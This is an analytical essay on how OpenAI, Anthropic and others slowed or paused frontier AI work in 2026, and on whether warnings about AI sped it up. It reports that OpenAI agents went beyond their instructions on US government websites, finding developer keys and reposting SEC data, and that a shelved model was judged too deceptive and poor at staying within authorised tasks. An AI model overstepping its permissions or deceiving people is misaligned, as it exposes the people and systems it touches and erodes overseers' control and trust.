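OpenAI was considering a joint slowdown before Amodei published his first essay on the subject. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause alongside rival laboratories. The company was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

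Amodei's essay appeared the next day and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check compliance.

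Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not require one. The second step depended on rivals and the third on governments. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. Their support may have made each company more confident that the others would cooperate, but it did not delay any model.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Each company could have postponed its own next model, but a joint delay is harder to arrange privately because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

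### OpenAI pauses again and shelves a model

OpenAI's second pause began on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, they found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret.

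OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. It gave no end date for the pause, which reportedly lasted 11 days.

OpenAI released a new model four days into the pause (Le Recul, *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau*, 2026). Google had earlier held back its chatbots, and OpenAI had held back GPT-2, while both continued their research. This time OpenAI stopped training its next models but released a finished one, which let it keep competing for customers.

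That same week, news broke that OpenAI had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision cancelled one release but did not end the research behind it.

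### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, among other steps, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, which delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes the pause.

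Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If these staff would otherwise have worked on improving its models, the transfer could slow its research for longer than six weeks.

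The most unusual measure was Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, but called Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment that might be extended.

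How much a wait could slow development depends on its length. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can't make progress on the next one until it is allowed to use the latest. A 14-day wait would then lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller than these rough upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

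### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted AI laboratories to agree on these limits. The proposal is therefore closer to a conditional pledge than to a decision by OpenAI to slow down.

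The proposal would require a developer with inadequate safeguards to stop at the next threshold, so Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* by calling it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But if safeguards improve as fast as capabilities, the limits could keep rising without slowing anyone.

The companies would also need to agree on how to measure a model's intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using perplexity a week earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit on intelligence would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

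Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. His reply did not settle what measure the two companies would accept instead.

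### Statements, pledges and delays

The announcements differ a great deal in how much they required of the developer.

| Date | Developer | Announcement | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two-week halt in reinforcement learning on its newest models, with the largest run still on hold | Delayed research |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Outside evaluators admitted; joint limits proposed | A firm commitment on checking, and a statement on pace |
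| 12 September | xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Support for a slower pace | Statement |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models paused | Delayed research |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Cancelled release |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Next pretraining run postponed to January | Delayed research |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models paused | Delayed release |
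| 30 November | Anthropic | 14-day wait before new models aid research | A limit on research |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Shared limits on superintelligence | Conditional pledge |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Reply on how to measure capabilities | Statement |

Every delay in the table came from OpenAI or Anthropic. There is no sign of a comparable delay at Google, Meta or xAI, although Hassabis and Musk had endorsed a slower pace. The day before Anthropic's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models to self-improvement, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

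There is also no sign that Chinese developers slowed down. In late September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on keeping it safe, but the agreement did not commit either country's companies to a slower pace.

### What six weeks is worth

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-week delay is worth

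14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

By the same calculation, OpenAI's two-week pause in August equals about 0.5 points, and its 11-day delay in September equals about 0.4. These figures assume that the company's progress stopped completely during each delay and that it did not make up the time afterwards. If AI has been advancing faster since the summer, as Amodei believes, each week of delay equals more points. At twice the old rate, a six-week delay would equal about 3.2 points.

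The index showed no slowdown in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

This near-tie limits how much Anthropic can slow the frontier alone. A company that delays by itself can slow the frontier by no more than its lead, and Anthropic had almost no lead on public models. If OpenAI carried on as before, it would reach the next level at about the date Anthropic would have, so a six-week delay at Anthropic would hardly slow the frontier. The delay could slow it by a month if Anthropic had an unreleased model that put it a month ahead.

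OpenAI's own pauses could change the result. Together they lasted about three and a half weeks, if the reported 11 days is right. If the two companies would otherwise have reached the next level on the same day, and the pauses delayed OpenAI by their full length, OpenAI would arrive three and a half weeks late and Anthropic six weeks late. The frontier would then slip by three and a half weeks, unless Google or another developer got there first. However, GPT-6.2 Astra came out after both pauses, so its score may already include some of their effect.

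Amodei defended the length of the delay by pointing out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Because the race is so close, a six-week delay sets Anthropic back significantly against its competitors, but a rival can also more easily offset the delay's effect on the frontier.

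The index covers only released models, so it cannot yet show whether the November delay had any effect. If pretraining, later training and safety tests took five months in total, a run due to start in mid-November would have produced a public model in April 2027. A six-week delay would move the launch to about the end of May, so nobody could notice the gap before the spring.

Even then, the delay would be hard to detect, because a loss of 1.6 points is about a third of the jump that Claude Fable 5.2 made in one release. Anthropic's pause in releases could also make progress look slower than it was by keeping a finished model off the index. OpenAI did the reverse in late September, when it released a model while its training was on hold.

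### Why the companies slowed down

Accidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face in August, and it began the September pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. A developer that cannot control its agents during training has a reason to stop even if nobody outside the company finds out. Publicity may still have affected how quickly OpenAI acted and how much it announced.

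The dates suggest that Anthropic's pledge had several causes. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Semafor reported. It was worried that its models were becoming able to design their own successors. By 2 September it had promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would help coordinate the pace of AI, and had linked this to the letter that many of its staff had signed, according to Fortune. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, so Anthropic was already planning a statement on the subject before his warning spread.

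Amodei wrote that the November delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the same explanation. If this is accurate, a new incident was not the immediate reason for the delay, but the July attack could still have influenced it. Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and raising security standards is one way to do that.

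Anthropic's reputation was also under attack. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. More than 100 people protested at its headquarters on the first day of trading, Nolan reported. The protesters, whom Coxon addressed, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The 14-day wait goes a very small way towards meeting that demand. This is weak evidence that the protest worked, because Anthropic had been discussing the same danger since June and had probably decided on at least some of the measures before the protest.

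Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or decided that six weeks would do the company little harm. But rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption had also spread over the weekend, so it is unclear how much of the rise was a response to the delay. The rise is still some evidence against the fear that public shareholders will always resist a slower pace.

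Fear of legislation explains the September pledges better than the delay Anthropic announced in November. Before the midterm elections, lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and a company that promises restraint can argue that a new law is unnecessary. But the Senate's talks had stalled by the end of September, and the elections were over when Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei also asked Congress for regulation in the announcement. One reader of StanislavKrym's post found it suspicious that the six-week delay would end about when the new Congress was due to sit.

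Commercial motives are harder to rule out. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. According to 刘, some investors were disappointed that OpenAI was not catching up. A company in that position loses a lot by holding back its next model, which makes its pauses more credible. However, some people online suspected that laboratories might start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders cannot easily tell when that happens.

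One reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, asking whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The staff transfers are the stronger answer, since a company between training runs would have no need to reassign more than 100 people indefinitely.

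Accidents and the models' growing power therefore seem to have been the main reasons for the delays. Persuasion probably mattered too, because the decision-makers had come to believe the dangers were real and many of their staff agreed. It is less clear that reputational pressure added much. It may have led the companies to announce more than they otherwise would have, but none of the delays followed a particular campaign as closely as OpenAI's revised Pentagon contract followed the ChatGPT boycott.

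### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit themselves. In August, David Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Critics fear that small competitors cannot afford the evaluators, audits and licences that a rich company can.

Amodei answered that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He thought some people treat all regulation as regulatory capture and others treat it all as a check on corporate power, when it depends on the rule (Fortune, 2026).

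The exemptions help a start-up only while it is small. If it grows enough to challenge the leaders, it will have to follow the same rules. A limit on the pace of progress could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect, which gives Anthropic an interest in its own proposal.

Other parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he opposes any rule that would shield AI companies that comply with regulation from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, strongly agreed on both points. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single national rule and protection from liability. The charge of regulatory capture also does not explain the six-week delay well, because the delay hurts Anthropic whether or not Congress passes a law.

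David Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, objects to AI companies appointing themselves to set the pace. Even if Amodei is sincere and correct about the danger, a delay leaves the decision with a few executives whom the public did not choose.

In September Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. In a November essay he called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside every frontier company. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry. But outside evaluators can report only whether a company is doing what it promised. Without a law, Anthropic will still decide for itself in January whether its next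 model is safe enough to train.

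## How warnings and pressure can speed development up

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that delayed training in 2026, both exist partly because their founders feared what advanced AI might do. This is the best-documented way that concern about a technology can speed it up. There is less evidence that criticism makes developers more secretive. The industry also paid for a political campaign against its critics, but it mostly failed in the 2026 elections. Nobody has estimated how much any of these effects sped up AI development.

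### Warnings that advertise the prize

Anyone who warns that a technology could end the world also tells investors and engineers how powerful it might be. Some of them will believe it is powerful but doubt that it is dangerous, or trust themselves to handle it better than others would.

People worried about the dangers of AI helped DeepMind get its early funding. In 2010 few investors took artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything the brain can, seriously. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher known for warning about AGI, introduced DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's firm put in £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. About two years later Hassabis told Elon Musk that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy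 them there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, also invested, though in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* he put his fund's final stake at only about 1%.

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, presents the post as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism, so Altman may have exaggerated, but the introduction to Thiel supports the claim about DeepMind. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told an interviewer people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to build AGI. People who warned about AGI were among the few who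 treated it as a real prospect when many researchers found the subject embarrassing.

The clearest evidence about OpenAI is an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman wrote that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that night that it was probably worth a conversation.

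Altman had taken the idea of stopping AI seriously but did not believe anyone could do it. For someone who believes that, a warning becomes a reason to build the technology before a less careful rival does. Campaigners who convince people that AI is dangerous, but not that it can be stopped, may therefore speed up its development.

Musk gave a simpler account in court in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues date that quarrel to a birthday party in July 2015, about two months after Altman's email, so the insult cannot have started the discussion, though it may have hardened Musk's resolve.

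The main reply is that money and better technology would have produced the race anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy, then auctioned themselves. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and the price reached $44 million before Hinton stopped the sale and chose Google. Facebook and Google were pursuing DeepMind by the end of that year. Three of the four bidders for Hinton's team were large companies looking for commercial advantage, and they could see that AI was valuable without hearing it from Yudkowsky.

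This reply is convincing about whether a race would have happened, but less so about when. Google hurried to release its chatbot only after ChatGPT's success. If fear of Google helped create OpenAI, that fear probably helped start the chatbot race earlier, unless another start-up would have started it at about the same time.

### Worried people who found competitors

Concern about a technology can also increase the number of developers. Several founders first tried to restrain an existing company, failed, and then started a rival. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk sat on a council that was supposed to oversee the safety of its work. It met once, and he decided it was "basically bullshit", according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Within months, he helped found OpenAI. An email published by OpenAI shows that Altman planned for its bylaws to require the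 board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

Anthropic began in a similar way. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought that the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that the group went to the board to try to push Altman out, and left when that failed. About 15 of them founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later it took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

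Musk registered xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter that he signed, so the letter did not prompt him to start the company (AFP, 2023, *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*). By July he had bought thousands of processors for it, and Reid Hoffman said he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause while speeding up one's own work (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Musk also had motives besides fear of AI. He complained that OpenAI, which he had wanted as an open "counterweight to Google", had become a closed company chasing maximum profit (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools*). Mowshowitz, who begged him not to go ahead, also mentioned Musk's complaint that ChatGPT was "too woke".

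A new competitor also makes later restraint less effective, because the leading company is no longer as far ahead. If worried employees build a company that cuts the lead from a year to two months, a six-month pause by the leader alone delays the frontier by two months instead of six. The newcomer can offset this by pausing too, as Anthropic did in 2026 after OpenAI's pauses, but progress then depends on the next developer behind them.

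### Whether a cautious leader speeds up the rest

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls the strategy behind his request to recruits a "Race to the Top". He argues that competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to adopt Anthropic's responsible practices, and that rivals can copy its published safety methods.

Amodei admits the strategy has "a real tension", because the lead that makes a company more influential also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

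Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks even the best safety practices are inadequate, in which case improving them would not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its good influence while doing less to speed up frontier development.

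Their disagreement depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling to second place, and how much faster its rivals work because it leads. Neither has measured either quantity. The near-tie between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 does not help, because the two models were released too close together for one to be a response to the other. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better evidence that a leader can speed up its rivals. But OpenAI startled Google with a popular product, so a company that led in research but released its models more slowly might not have the same effect.

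### Secrecy and less exposed developers

Criticism might also lead companies to disclose less about their work, because publishing a safety report gives critics material and a company may escape attention by saying nothing.

AI developers seem to disclose less than they used to. They averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly covered companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI. Fortune reported that an expert on AI governance called Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". In October 2026, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents in which its models got out of control (ИноСМИ's translation of a Politico interview (2026)).

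Competition explains most of this better than criticism does. Google's stricter publication rules, for example, followed ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023. Competition can also favour openness. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a model openly would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funded, according to an email quoted by Willison. Critics have mostly asked for more disclosure, and have sometimes got it. The undisclosed incidents are the most likely exception, since OpenAI got much bad publicity for those it did reveal, but there is no evidence of why it kept the others quiet.

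It is also unclear whether secrecy speeds a field up. It slows rivals down by making methods harder to copy, but rivals may also hurry because they fear what a secretive competitor is doing. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create.

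There is more evidence that work moves to developers who are less exposed to criticism. Clearview AI kept supplying the police when larger companies withdrew, and German drug companies built their biotechnology plants abroad. In most such cases, the move only cancels some of the delay that critics caused. The technology arrives earlier only if the new developer is faster than the old one would have been without the pressure. This may have happened when Google's chatbot researchers left in frustration at its caution, because their start-up, Character, released chatbots before Google did.

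### Organised opposition

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). It wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman, now OpenAI's president. Other donors, including Anthropic's Amodei, backed a rival network, Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards.

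These committees were responding more to the prospect of legislation than to public shaming. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says they were modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's law on the safety of large AI models. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

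The industry then grew more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but he told staff he did not plan to give the second half, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, linked his decision to an intense backlash. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the network received no new donations in the third quarter, while committees that favoured AI safety became a major source of campaign money.

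AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. The most the industry spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

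Other figures make the industry's defeat look larger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races to be decided, but that tally combines AI money with cryptocurrency money. White later reported, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), that cryptocurrency committees accounted for about $170 million of the total. Democrats also won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of the Republicans the committees backed might have lost whatever they said about AI.

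The opposition is therefore real, but there is no sign that it has sped up AI development. It could have had that effect before the election if legislators dropped bills for fear of becoming the committees' next target, but nobody has shown that they did. That fear has probably faded since then.

Opponents also describe caution as surrender to China. This argument could speed development up if calls for a slowdown led governments to give their own companies more money or fewer rules. That is conjecture, because governments were already treating AI as a strategic race before the calls of 2026. Amodei shares part of the concern, but argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him.

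### Whether disruptive protest loses support

Protest can also turn people against a cause. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff asked people in six experiments to read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported movements that blocked roads or damaged property less than those that used milder tactics. In five of the experiments, they also became less favourable to the cause itself.

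But a radical group can help a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics. In a survey of the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

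These results suggest that StopAI's blockades could reduce support for StopAI while making PauseAI look reasonable, provided the public can tell the two groups apart. They measure short-term opinion about other causes, so they are weak evidence about the pace of AI. Losing public support would also make a campaign less able to slow a technology, which is different from speeding it up.

### How large the acceleration could be

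Of these effects, only the founding of competitors can be estimated even roughly. The expected acceleration is the chance that a company would not have been founded without warnings about AI, multiplied by how much sooner the frontier advanced because of that company. Suppose there is a 25% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, and that its existence brought today's models forward by a year. The warnings then sped AI up by three months on average, about twice the length of Anthropic's six-week delay. If the chance is only 5% and the gain four months, the acceleration is about six days. The founding documents are consistent with either estimate, because they show what the founders were thinking but not what Google and other competitors would have done without OpenAI.
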